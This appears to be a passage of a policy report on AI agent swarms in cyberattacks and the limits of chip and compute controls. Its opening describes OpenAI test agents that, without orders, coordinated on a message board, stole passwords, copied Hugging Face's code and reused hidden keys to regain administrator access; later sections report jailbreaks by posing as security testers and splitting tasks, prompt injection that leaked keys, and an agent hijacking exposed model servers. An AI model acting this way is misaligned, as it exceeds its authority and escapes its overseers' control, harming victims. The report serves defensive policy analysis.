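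The evidence is mixed on how well the agents' coordination survived disruption. OpenAI erased the first message board on July 6, and agents had a new one two days later. The eleven agents that the investigators' AI analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early July 12, but that afternoon other agents were collecting passwords from Hugging Face servers in four regions, and the following night they copied the company's source code. On July 19, agents running a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access.

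Even so, every agent depended on OpenAI's servers. Activity on the board fell sharply after the mass stoppage on July 12, probably because something outside the agents' control ended their runs, though the investigators do not know what. OpenAI began stopping the remaining tests on July 19 and later locked away the research model's weights. If a worm carried its own model, as the one in the Toronto experiment was designed to do, the owners of infected computers would have no central servers to shut down.

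### What the incident means for compute controls

Rules on who may buy chips would not have prevented this attack. OpenAI had lawful access to the computing power, export controls are not aimed at leading American laboratories, and a customer check would have raised no concerns. Rules that apply above a training threshold could cover a developer like OpenAI, but requiring it to test its models would not have been enough, because the attack arose from a test. The law would have had to require secure testing, which is a rule about how a company uses its chips rather than whether it may have them.

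The amount of computing would not have exposed the agents either. Fetterman notes that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. That work was legitimate, and it involved far more agents than the attack on Hugging Face.

Compute still mattered, because the agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to join the message board. Probably few criminals could have paid for tens of thousands of such agents in July 2026, so limits on chips might still hold back an outsider who wanted to repeat the attack on purpose. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. The main obstacle would then be the cost of running them. Defenders also need chips, as Hugging Face did when commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack because the records of it looked like hacking,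 and the company ran an open-weight model on its own hardware.

OpenAI ran the agents, so it was in the best position to stop them, and it had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff linked it to agents in an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says it has since introduced monitoring of agents' reasoning that would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. California sued the company on November 16, 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

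## Reports of criminals and states using groups of agents

In the cases that companies and journalists have reported since November 2025, people chose the targets and started the agents, whereas nobody had ordered OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The attacks that people started give a better idea of what an ordinary attacker gains from agents, how much work people still have to do, and whose computers run the models.

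### State-linked campaigns

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

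A person entered a target, and a framework built around Claude divided the attack into small technical jobs for separate Claude agents. One agent might scan a network while another tested stolen passwords. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. The attack used the division into harmless-looking parts described among the threat models, but sent all the requests to one company. Its length and persistence eventually exposed it.

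Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and what data to take. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, the agents spent two to six hours extracting data, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the review. Measured by time, people did about 3 to 5% of the work in these examples. Anthropic's overall estimate of people's share, 10 to 20%, presumably includes other tasks, such as choosing targets.

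At the campaign's peak, the agents carried out several operations per second, but Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Most of the attack tools were free programs that security testers already use, so the main novelty was the automation.

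Over ten days, Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them. It does not disclose whether the group had bought the accounts or stolen them.

Less than a year later, many more attackers were working this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one espionage operation, Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduate students, targeted about 50 organisations. They routinely ran swarms in which a lead agent sent parts of the work to many others at once. The operators saved target lists and stolen passwords between sessions so new agents could continue where earlier ones had stopped. Another 13 agents collected public documents, including American military and government pages, on a schedule without human input. One automated search of network equipment found more than a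 dozen possible unknown flaws in a month.

A Russian espionage group used agents to check whether security products detected its malicious software. When a product did, the agents changed and rebuilt the software until it was no longer detected. Hammond and colleagues had expected this kind of flexibility to make swarms harder to disable. People still intervened in this operation to improve the agents' instructions.

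Across the September cases, people generally kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from stolen data. Anthropic adds that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. Operations with less supervision cost less and can reach more victims, but they do not necessarily do more harm to each one.

### Attacks on more than 1,200 websites

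The largest reported campaign by number of targets began on September 25, 2026. According to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), one hacker set agents to work on more than 1,200 websites over several weeks and did not have to help them once they started. The agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance maker SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins.

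*Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used a free tool called Cairn to launch a swarm of AI agents against online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, discovered the campaign and found several other criminals using Cairn to launch swarms. One of them obtained credit card data.

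The hacker used about $5,000 worth of tokens from DeepSeek's models and Claude Code, or about $50 for each company breached and $4 for each website attacked. At that price an attacker can afford many failures, and only about one attack in twelve succeeded. This rate was much lower than in most of the laboratory experiments, where researchers had made every target vulnerable.

The number of companies breached is a poor measure of the damage. Deere said it had no indication that the attacker had reached sensitive information, SharkNinja said the affected site held no sensitive data, and Cummins was investigating a website run by an outside supplier. Companies have reasons to play down a breach, but an online shop's website may be much easier to break into than the company's internal network.

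### A botnet in a dental clinic

One much smaller case clearly meets the definition of a botnet. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, published in July 2026, analyses 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking criminal who controlled eight computers in a dental clinic. He used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI agent. He asked in Russian which machines were online or what files a doctor's computer held, and the agent sent the necessary commands to the bots.

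The infected computers ran a simple script with no language model, so this was a single agent operating an ordinary botnet. The agent wrote the control software, installed it on a rented server and fixed most of the faults. The criminal wrote only 11% of the text in a month of logs.

The "six minutes" in the title refer to an episode in March 2026. Security products had begun blocking the botnet's old command-and-control channel, so the criminal told the agent to move to a new one. The new server was running six minutes later. But when he came back from a break, no bots had connected, because the old server was still receiving some of their traffic. All the bots were back online 2 hours and 40 minutes after his first instruction.

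That is still fast enough to weaken the effect of a takedown. The instructions for rebuilding the whole system fit into three text files totaling about five kilobytes. The criminal could give these files to a new agent on another server, or share them with someone who had never run a botnet. TrendAI therefore recommends that defenders who remove a server also block the network traffic and watch for bots trying to reconnect.

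The criminal had persuaded Gemini that he was an authorised security tester, but the model refused when he asked for a program that would spread through a network by itself. He then moved on to other tasks. The botnet could still grow, since the logs show him asking for a link to infect a new machine, but he had to find each victim himself.

### Stolen accounts and exposed model servers

Programs usually identify themselves to a commercial AI service with an API key, a long password linked to a customer's account. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense. According to Anthropic, criminals can sell a stolen key, use it for their own attacks, and hide behind its owner, who appears responsible for the activity.

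In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks using only stolen keys. The activist's software looked for keys that customers had accidentally left in public software packages, and switched between them so that the malicious requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. The campaign had 42 targets, and the activist got into the internal systems of at least 14.

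Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In a separate operation, a Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions that caused an AI company's automated testing system to reveal its keys, and the criminal's agents then switched to those keys. The criminal tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days but never got access to the unreleased Claude model they were seeking.

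Stolen keys also supply a black market. Brokers sell them to unauthorised resellers, who offer cheap access to leading models and replace each key when it stops working. One group advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Claude logins for resale.

In October 2026, an autonomous agent attacked the coding platform OpenCode for at least two days. The company said the attackers had entered the accounts of 1.4% of its users. They spent the users' money, and some people lost as much as $1,700, according to reporting cited by Forlini.

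An attacker can also hijack a server that already runs a model. Some owners of open-weight models leave their servers reachable from the internet without adequate protection. In *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported on October 26 that a malicious agent was looking for such exposed models to hijack. The agent was also recruiting other agents for an operation that used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

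An AI company can cancel a stolen key, but only the owner supervises an open-weight model on a private server. An agent that captured many such servers would have much of what the Toronto worm was designed to obtain, with the difficult step of installing a model already done. The search shows that someone has tried to do this, but not that an agent can capture enough servers, or keep them long enough, to support a large swarm.

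The table compares the main cases by who supplied the compute.

| Case | Agents and targets | What people still did | How it came to light | Whose compute ran the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored campaign, 2025 | Number of agents not disclosed; about 30 organisations | Chose targets and approved major steps | Anthropic detected it | Anthropic's, through accounts; whether bought or stolen not disclosed |
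| Chinese-speaking group with students, 2026 | Swarms, plus 13 scheduled agents; about 50 organisations | Built the workflows and carried out some break-ins | Anthropic investigated | Anthropic's, through accounts; payment not disclosed |
| Dental-clinic botnet, 2026 | One agent; eight computers | Gave orders and looked for victims | TrendAI obtained the logs; how is not disclosed | Google's; payment not disclosed. The control server was rented |
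| French-speaking activist, 2026 | Number of agents not disclosed; 42 organisations | Set the goals and published the stolen data | Anthropic investigated | Anthropic's, through stolen keys |
| Theft of AI companies' keys, 2026 | Number of agents not disclosed; about 30 companies | Defined the scope for each target | Anthropic investigated | AI companies', through the criminal's own keys and then victims' keys |
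| Cairn campaign, 2026 | Many agents; more than 1,200 websites | Started the agents and paid for them | A NorForge researcher found it | DeepSeek and Claude models; about $5,000 in tokens |
| Search for exposed models, 2026 | One agent known to be searching | Unclear | News report in October | Other people's model servers were the intended source |

None of these cases clearly involves attackers running a model on their own GPUs, so a ban on selling them advanced chips would have made little direct difference. The AI companies could stop most of the attacks by closing accounts, but this took longer when attackers used stolen keys, because they looked like customers.

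### Influence operations

Fake personas need less computing power than hacking agents because they mainly write short texts. Anthropic found nine influence operations that used Claude, several of them with hundreds of fake accounts. But there is little evidence that the agents behind these accounts coordinated with one another.

A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news websites, an account on X for each, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. On September 11, 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. One central system produced the articles and distributed them to all the sites, which made the sites look coordinated. Simple software could keep such a network synchronised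 without any discussion between agents.

An operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, came closer to the persona swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe. Its members shared an agent platform that kept long-term memory files and could produce content without a person directing each session. They had Claude read roughly 8,400 messages by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live conversations with his contacts. The operators used the same playbook across the platform. But a committee approved material, and Anthropic describes no agents that planned together or assigned work to one another.

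Most of the content in the nine operations attracted little or no genuine engagement, in several cases because Anthropic intervened early. The operations reached their largest real audiences through state media, including radio and television. This supports the earlier doubt that cheaper posts alone would reach more people. Anthropic cannot observe what happens to a text after it leaves Claude, so its estimates of reach depend on public posts and information from other companies.

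Another operation, run by a single person in Bangladesh, switched between 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection.

### Official assessments of the rise in attacks

Individual cases don't show whether attacks with agents are becoming more common. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a wider view because organisations in many sectors report incidents to it. On November 3, 2026, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Software makers were finding many more flaws at that point, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks that exploited them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

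Three weeks later the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post on how organisations can defend themselves against attacks by agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen such attacks rise markedly since September. The agency attributed the rise largely to attack software that anyone can get, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of AI access. The programs it listed include Cairn and Artex, the most prominent, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October.

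The NCSC found that the weaknesses the agents exploited were not new, and said their tools let them do nothing a typical attacker couldn't, but the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost less. They were also easy to detect because they generated so much activity, though later programs might be better at hiding. Good basic security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

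Both statements may be true, since attackers can use AI more often without exploiting the newly discovered flaws. "A marked rise" is also not a measured rate, and some of it may come from investigators getting better at recognising attacks by agents. But the NCSC's concern has continued to grow. In early December, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which warns that progress in leading models has changed the risk for all organisations.

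According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure, such as energy and water services, around the world since at least October. The warning is evidence of wider attempts but not of equally wide damage, because some targets may not have been breached.

### Attacks that AI companies cannot see

The evidence about named cases comes disproportionately from companies that detected attackers using their services. Anthropic can examine requests to Claude before an attack reaches its victim, and can sometimes connect activity across several accounts. It cannot do this for a model that an attacker runs offline. A list of cases from Anthropic will therefore contain many attacks that used Claude, whatever their share of all attacks.

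A company knows only about the misuse it catches, even on its own service. Another analysis by Anthropic covers 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigations identified these accounts, so the data exclude attackers who escaped both. The September cases are even more selective because Anthropic chose them as especially notable or novel, so they cannot show how often a typical attacker uses a swarm.

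Bans can make the evidence less complete. Sabin reports that some blocked users moved to open models. Anthropic could no longer follow most of their activity after that, so its records would look much the same whether a ban stopped an attacker, delayed one or only led the attacker to use an open model instead.

Anthropic also has an interest in this subject, since it sells closed models and its chief executive has argued that governments may need to restrict open ones. But there is evidence from other sources that attackers use open models. The NCSC names these models as a cause of the recent rise, and the Cairn attacker used models from DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. That attacker bought tokens, however, so the case does not show anyone running an open model on private hardware.

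Investigators who start from the victim can find attacks regardless of which model the attacker used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines information from Gemini with investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. This gives broader coverage, but victims' records show what an attacker did and may not reveal which model chose the actions. Hugging Face, for example, could not identify the model that had attacked it. Investigators also miss break-ins that victims never notice and so never report.

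The absence of attackers' own GPUs from the table is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses them. Cost is a better reason to think that attacks run on them are still uncommon. The Cairn attacker broke into about 100 companies for $5,000, without buying or maintaining a server that could run a capable model. Attackers have more reason to use their own hardware if they keep losing accounts or want to run a swarm for months without an AI company watching.

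## What hardware malicious agents need

Paying an AI company for access to a model is cheap and convenient, but the company can close the account. Attackers who want to avoid this have to run an open-weight model on chips they buy, rent or steal. The amount of hardware they need varies greatly with the task. One old GPU can generate all the posts for a large disinformation campaign, whereas ten thousand hacking agents running continuously would need a small data centre.

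### Fitting a model onto one chip

A GPU has to hold a model's weights in its own memory to run the model at full speed. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each, so a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming GPU, has 32 GB. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up 13.5 GB and fits easily.

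The chip also needs working memory for the text that the model is reading and writing. At 0.25 megabytes per token, a plausible figure for a model of this size, the 18.5 GB left on the RTX 5090 has room for about 74,000 tokens. Hundreds of short social media posts could share that space, but two or three hacking agents might fill it because each builds up a long record of commands and results.

Speed depends largely on how fast the chip can read its memory, because it has to read all the weights to produce each token. The RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 GB per second, so it can generate a single text with this model at no more than 1,800/13.5 ≈ 133 tokens per second. The V100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2017, reads half as fast, so its limit is about 67 tokens per second. A chip can use each read of the weights to generate several texts at once, so it produces more tokens in total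 when several agents share it.

### Compute for disinformation, phishing and fraud

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated how much computing power an attacker would need for four kinds of campaign. Puri, who works at the American research organisation RAND, began with the size of the models. He collected test results for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and averaged six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following. For each date, he took the models that had passed a given score and recorded the size of the smaller ones. The size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%, so 35% was a middling score.

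Puri then modelled each campaign on a real one, so that the scale would be realistic.

| Campaign | Real case | What the AI has to produce | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Fraud in 2015 that cost the network company Ubiquiti over $46 million | 2,500–25,000 emails of 100–500 tokens, and two images | 15–30 days |
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets on Brexit | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens | 15–30 days |
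| Voice cloning | Phone scams that imitate someone the victim knows | One spoken reply of 10–30 tokens | 1–2 seconds |
| Sexual deepfakes | DeepNude, a 2019 program that produced fake nude images from ordinary photos | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |

He ran small open models on a V100 and measured how much calculation and memory traffic each text, image or piece of speech required. The computing speed that a campaign needs, C, is the total work W divided by the time available T:

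C = W/T

Puri calculated C for many random combinations of model size, message length and the other quantities, and took the range that covered 95% of the results. He then multiplied the upper end by ten to allow for work he had not counted, such as researching the victims, and divided the lower end by ten in case attackers found more efficient methods.

Ten V100s had more capacity than even these padded upper estimates required for any campaign. Puri writes that such a cluster would cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay. A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could meet much of each estimated range. The disinformation campaign needs so little hardware because even its largest version in the table, with 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each in 15 days, requires fewer than eight tokens per second.

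Puri cites research suggesting that small models are convincing enough for this result to matter. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that an open model with seven billion weights was about as politically persuasive as many larger ones. In other studies, people recognised fake faces and voices from small models only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

But a campaign needs more than computing power. The phishing simulation assumes that the attacker already controls company email accounts, and the disinformation estimate leaves out the work of creating 13,000 accounts and keeping them open. For these campaigns, accounts may be harder to get than chips.

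The study is also a limited guide to agents. Puri last consulted his online sources in May 2025, so the benchmark data are probably about a year and a half old. He counted only models with fewer than 30 billion weights, and he accepts that their ability to carry out the campaigns is not fully proven. He also notes that developers may tune models to the tests, which inflates their scores. Most importantly for botnets, none of the four campaigns involves breaking into a computer. A post needs one call to the model, whereas the Toronto worm needed hundreds for each target.

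### Why a lower limit would catch ordinary users

If ten old chips are enough, regulators might consider compute limits low enough to cover them. Puri tested this idea by estimating how much computing five ordinary uses of AI require. The last row of the table is a separate calculation for the disinformation campaign. It counts two operations per weight for each token, with 2 to 30 billion weights and 2.5 to 10 million tokens.

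| Use | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call centre | 10–100 |
| Checking a day's email for phishing at a firm of 1,000 people | 100–1,000 |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car for four hours | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1,000,000 |
| Training a system that recommends products or adverts | 1,000,000–10,000,000 |
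| Disinformation campaign (calculated) | 10,000–600,000 |

Puri writes that every ordinary workload needs more computation than every malicious campaign, but in his own figures the call centre and the email checks need less than the disinformation campaign. His figure for email also seems too low. He assumes 800,000 tokens, but 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each would make 10 million. With that number, the estimate rises to about 10,000 trillion operations, the same as the smallest disinformation campaign.

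Puri's broader point still holds, because malicious and legitimate uses require overlapping amounts of computing. A limit of 10,000 trillion operations might stop the smallest disinformation campaign, but it would also apply to one self-driving car on an afternoon's drive. A V100 GPU running at its standard full speed of about 15 trillion operations per second reaches that limit in 11 minutes. Regulators would therefore have to supervise nearly every GPU in use, including those in laboratories, hospitals and gaming computers, and they could not identify criminals from the amount of computing alone. Puri calculates that the protein experiment used enough computing to create hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content.

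Puri also considers the objection that compute limits would at least keep campaigns small. He accepts this for mass surveillance and drone swarms, where more computing does more harm. But he argues that a small campaign can be enough to do harm, and describes the Brexit accounts as "thought to have influenced" a major political event. This example is weaker than he suggests, because researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, so a small campaign may also be ineffective.

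### How capable a model on one GPU is in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found from data up to August 2025 that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, then priced under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag might be somewhat longer in real use, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular tests.

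Small models have since improved a great deal. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compares the best open models that fit on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. In May 2024 the best was Llama 3 70B, which scored 10 on a combined index of tests. Two years later Qwen3.6 27B, with fewer than half as many weights, scored 46. The article describes the trend as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. This is an overstatement, since a score of 20 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10, but the models have clearly improved on unchanged hardware.

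The next model in the same family, Qwen3.8 27B, came out in August 2026. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) reports that it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on that index and scored one point below two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights, which are about 28 and 63 times larger.

Harder tests lower most scores, but the small model seems to have lost far more ground than the leaders when the index adopted them. Artificial Analysis, which compiles the index, revised it several times in the autumn. In September the company adopted a new version of a command-line test and added an office automation test with secret questions. In *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, the larger of the two open models scored 36, against 53 for the leaders. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gave the small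 model only 20. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* puts OpenAI's model at 57, possibly on a different version of the index, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

Private test questions probably explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that the best open models were about four months behind. Both estimates cover open models of any size, many of them much too large for one consumer GPU. Together, these figures suggest that a model on one consumer GPU is probably about a year behind the leaders, and perhaps more, on the long tasks that hacking agents perform.

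The Toronto worm experiment shows how the gap affects an attack. Guan and colleagues list the weaknesses of models that fit on one GPU. Such a model may try to gain administrator rights before it has any access to the machine, or repeat an attack that has already failed. It loses track of which connection leads to which target, forgets passwords it found earlier and writes code with basic errors. Sometimes it correctly identifies a weakness in a web server but doesn't know the exact commands to exploit it. Guan and colleagues attribute much of this to missing knowledge rather than poor reasoning, and their harness helped by supplying technical details at the right moment. An attacker can therefore close part of the gap with better software, which needs no additional chips.

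### From 100,000 posts to 10,000 agents

Suppose someone wants 100,000 social media posts of 50 tokens each, and one GPU writes 50 tokens per second. The work takes

100,000 × 50/50 = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

If the campaign lasts two weeks, the chip is busy for about 8% of the time. This assumes that the model writes each post directly, without a long chain of reasoning first. Hosting companies charge about $0.50 per million tokens that Qwen3.8 27B reads and $3.00 per million that it writes, according to Artificial Analysis. If the model reads 150 tokens of instructions before each post, the whole set costs about $22.50, with $7.50 for reading and $15.00 for writing.

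Hacking agents cost far more because they work through many steps and reread much of their record at each one. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.8 27B read about 77 tokens for every token it wrote. The average task took 28.8 minutes and cost $3.53. At 64 tokens per second, writing cost only about $0.33, so reading presumably accounted for most of the rest.

An agent that did such tasks without a break would complete 50 a day and cost 50 × $3.53 ≈ $176. Ten thousand agents would cost about $1.8 million a day, or $53 million for 30 days. The tests do not measure hacking, and the 28.8 minutes exclude time spent waiting for commands to finish. An agent attacking slow websites would use fewer tokens per hour and cost less.

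Attackers who own their hardware can keep text in the GPU's working memory instead of paying for it repeatedly. If an RTX 5090 can hold two hacking agents, 10,000 agents need 5,000 of these chips. At $2,500 each, the chips would cost $12.5 million, not including the computers they run in. At full load, they would draw nearly three megawatts, enough to power more than 2,000 American homes.

Renting data-centre GPUs would be cheaper for a short campaign. An 80 GB GPU can hold the 13.5 GB model and ten agents that each keep about 27,000 tokens in memory, so ten thousand agents would need 1,000 GPUs. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per GPU, they would cost $72,000 a day, or about $2.2 million for 30 days. This estimate is optimistic for the attacker because it assumes that every chip stays fully occupied and that the agents can work with short memories. If only two agents shared each chip, the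 month would cost about $11 million.

Running 10,000 agents for a month therefore costs about $2 million to $53 million, depending on how the attacker pays for the compute. A government could afford this, and perhaps a very successful criminal group could too. The attacker who used Cairn against more than 1,200 websites spent about $5,000, which would keep 10,000 agents running for about four minutes at the token prices above.

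That attacker's cost per website is about $4, close to the cost of one test task. Cheap tokens are therefore enough for many short attacks, and most attackers don't need 10,000 agents at once.

A small open model also saves less money than its size suggests. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra costs $6.24 per task, less than twice as much as Qwen3.8 27B, and finishes in 22.2 minutes. If Astra succeeds twice as often on difficult targets, it costs less per successful break-in than Qwen.

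### How well the leash holds

Rob T. Lee's "leash" on a swarm consists of the cost of compute and supervision by the company that hosts the model. The calculations show that the cost of compute hardly matters for a disinformation campaign, and it did little to stop the Cairn attacker. It becomes a serious obstacle only when an attacker wants to run a very large number of agents or keep them running for a long time.

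Another specialist Sabin interviewed, Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, said that persistent swarms could already cause many billions in damage. He thought breaking into a few software companies with many customers would be enough to cause harm worldwide. A handful of capable agents might be able to do this, and their computing would cost very little compared with the damage. But major software providers are probably better defended than the small online shops in the Cairn campaign, so the attack would require more skill than a large number of cheap agents could supply.

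#### Stolen compute

The strongest challenge to Lee's argument is that attackers can steal the compute. Guan and colleagues compare worms by the cost of each additional infection. Traditional worms spread at almost no cost per machine, and one of them, NotPetya, caused more than $10 billion in damage in 2017. A worm that captures GPUs, as the Toronto design was meant to do, would also spread at little cost to the attacker because its victims would pay for the computing power it uses to reason. AI companies would also be unable to supervise it.

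Some attackers are already looking for AI hardware and the accounts connected to it. *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* (Arribas Lopez, 2026) describes AI gateways, programs that control a company's access to AI services and often have wide permissions in its cloud account. An attacker who takes over a gateway may gain computing power as well as access to the cloud account. *NadMesh Botnet* (SA_Admin_Staff, 2026) summarises a report on a botnet that searches for exposed AI tools, including Ollama, a common program for running open models. The botnet's operator claims to have collected 3,811 access keys for Amazon's cloud service, which could let a criminal rent GPUs in the victims' names if the keys have the necessary permissions. This evidence is weak because it comes from a forum post repeating a criminal's claim, but it is consistent with the October report of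 an agent searching for exposed models.

Stolen compute costs the attacker little, but the supply is limited. If ten agents can share an 80 GB GPU, a swarm of 10,000 needs 1,000 of these GPUs. If owners find and remove the intruder after ten days on average, as in the earlier examples, the swarm loses 100 GPUs a day and must capture another 100 every day to stay the same size.

#### Scarcer and probably better watched

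Suitable GPUs are much harder to find than vulnerable cameras. Nvidia shipped an estimated 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, while a researcher quoted by CyberScoop put the number of insecure devices at hundreds of millions. The real difference is larger, because the GPU figure includes well-defended chips. A single server often contains several GPUs, so there are fewer machines to break into than chips, although each break-in yields more computing power.

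Owners also have more reason to watch a GPU than a camera. A hijacked camera can send traffic for months while still recording, without its owner noticing. A hijacked GPU runs slower for its owner and uses much more electricity when it would otherwise be idle. If the GPU is rented, the extra hours may appear on the bill. Owners would therefore probably detect a hijacked GPU sooner, although this is an inference rather than a measured result. Exposed model servers suggest that some owners pay little attention to their machines, and modest extra use may go unnoticed on a GPU already busy with AI work.

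Gaming computers add to the supply. Their owners are less likely to have professional security staff, but they switch the computers off, use home internet connections and may notice when a game becomes slow. Most of these computers also have less graphics memory than an RTX 5090, which limits the size of the model or the number of agents they can run.

Hardware therefore constrains attackers who steal compute less, but they are still limited by the number of GPUs they can capture and keep, instead of by their budget. The Toronto design lets each GPU serve more machines by having weaker ones send it their queries, but those machines still have to share its output. A worm could reach a hundred thousand cameras this way and still be able to run its model for only a few hundred attacks at a time. A prompt worm largely avoids this shortage because it spreads through agents that already have a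 working model.

### Number, duration and capability

For attackers who pay, the number of agents and the length of the campaign draw on the same budget:

cost = agents × hours × price per agent-hour

At the token prices for Qwen3.8 27B, an agent costs about $7.35 an hour. A budget of $5,000 buys one agent for 28 days, 28 agents for one day, or 680 agents for an hour. Attackers who need speed can run many agents briefly, since a parallel search may find a weakness before defenders react. The budget restricts them more if they want to run a large swarm continuously.

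This is the main difference from a conventional botnet, which can wait for months at almost no cost. But attackers can combine the two by running many agents briefly to find and infect devices, leaving simple software on those devices, and restarting a few agents when they need new targets or a new control server. The criminal with the dental-clinic botnet already worked in a similar way with one agent and eight computers. In such a network, most machines need no GPU, and the expensive agents run only part of the time.

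A model does better when it reasons for longer, but it also occupies the chip for longer. Artificial Analysis tested Qwen3.8 27B at four settings.

| Reasoning setting | Score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Extra high | 20 | 28.8 |
| Medium | 18 | 23.3 |
| Low | 16 | 19.7 |
| None | 10 | 13.3 |

Switching from the highest setting to the lowest one that still uses reasoning lets an attacker attempt about 46% more tasks in the same time (28.8/19.7 ≈ 1.46), but the score falls by a fifth. This may help an attacker targeting a thousand poorly defended websites, but it would hurt one targeting a single difficult system, where the weaker agent might fail every time.

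The limit on capability is also the most likely to weaken, because open models keep improving on the same hardware. A commentary in Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for anyone being able to run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5.0 on a desktop computer. If small models continue to trail the strongest ones by about a year, a chip shortage will delay when a given ability reaches consumer hardware, but not for long. Defenders can use that delay to fix the weaknesses that the stronger models find first.

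It is less clear whether running large numbers of agents will become cheaper. Puri notes that OpenAI charged about 15 times less for output from GPT-4.1 than it did in early 2023 for output from GPT-4, an older model of roughly comparable ability. But Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, which could keep prices high. More efficient models would let each stolen GPU support more agents.

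For now, a shortage of chips mainly restricts attackers who want thousands of agents running at once for weeks. It has much less effect on an attacker who needs a dozen agents for a day, and almost none on one who only wants to fill social media with posts.

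## What chip and computing rules can reach

Rules on chips and computing can limit a large, long-running swarm only if they keep enough hardware away from the attacker or let someone switch that hardware off. Governments wrote most of the current rules for other purposes. The United States restricts chip exports mainly to slow China's military and AI industry, and training thresholds apply to companies that build the largest models. Checks on customers come closest to reaching the attackers described so far, most of whom ran their agents on somebody else's computers.

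### US export controls since 2022

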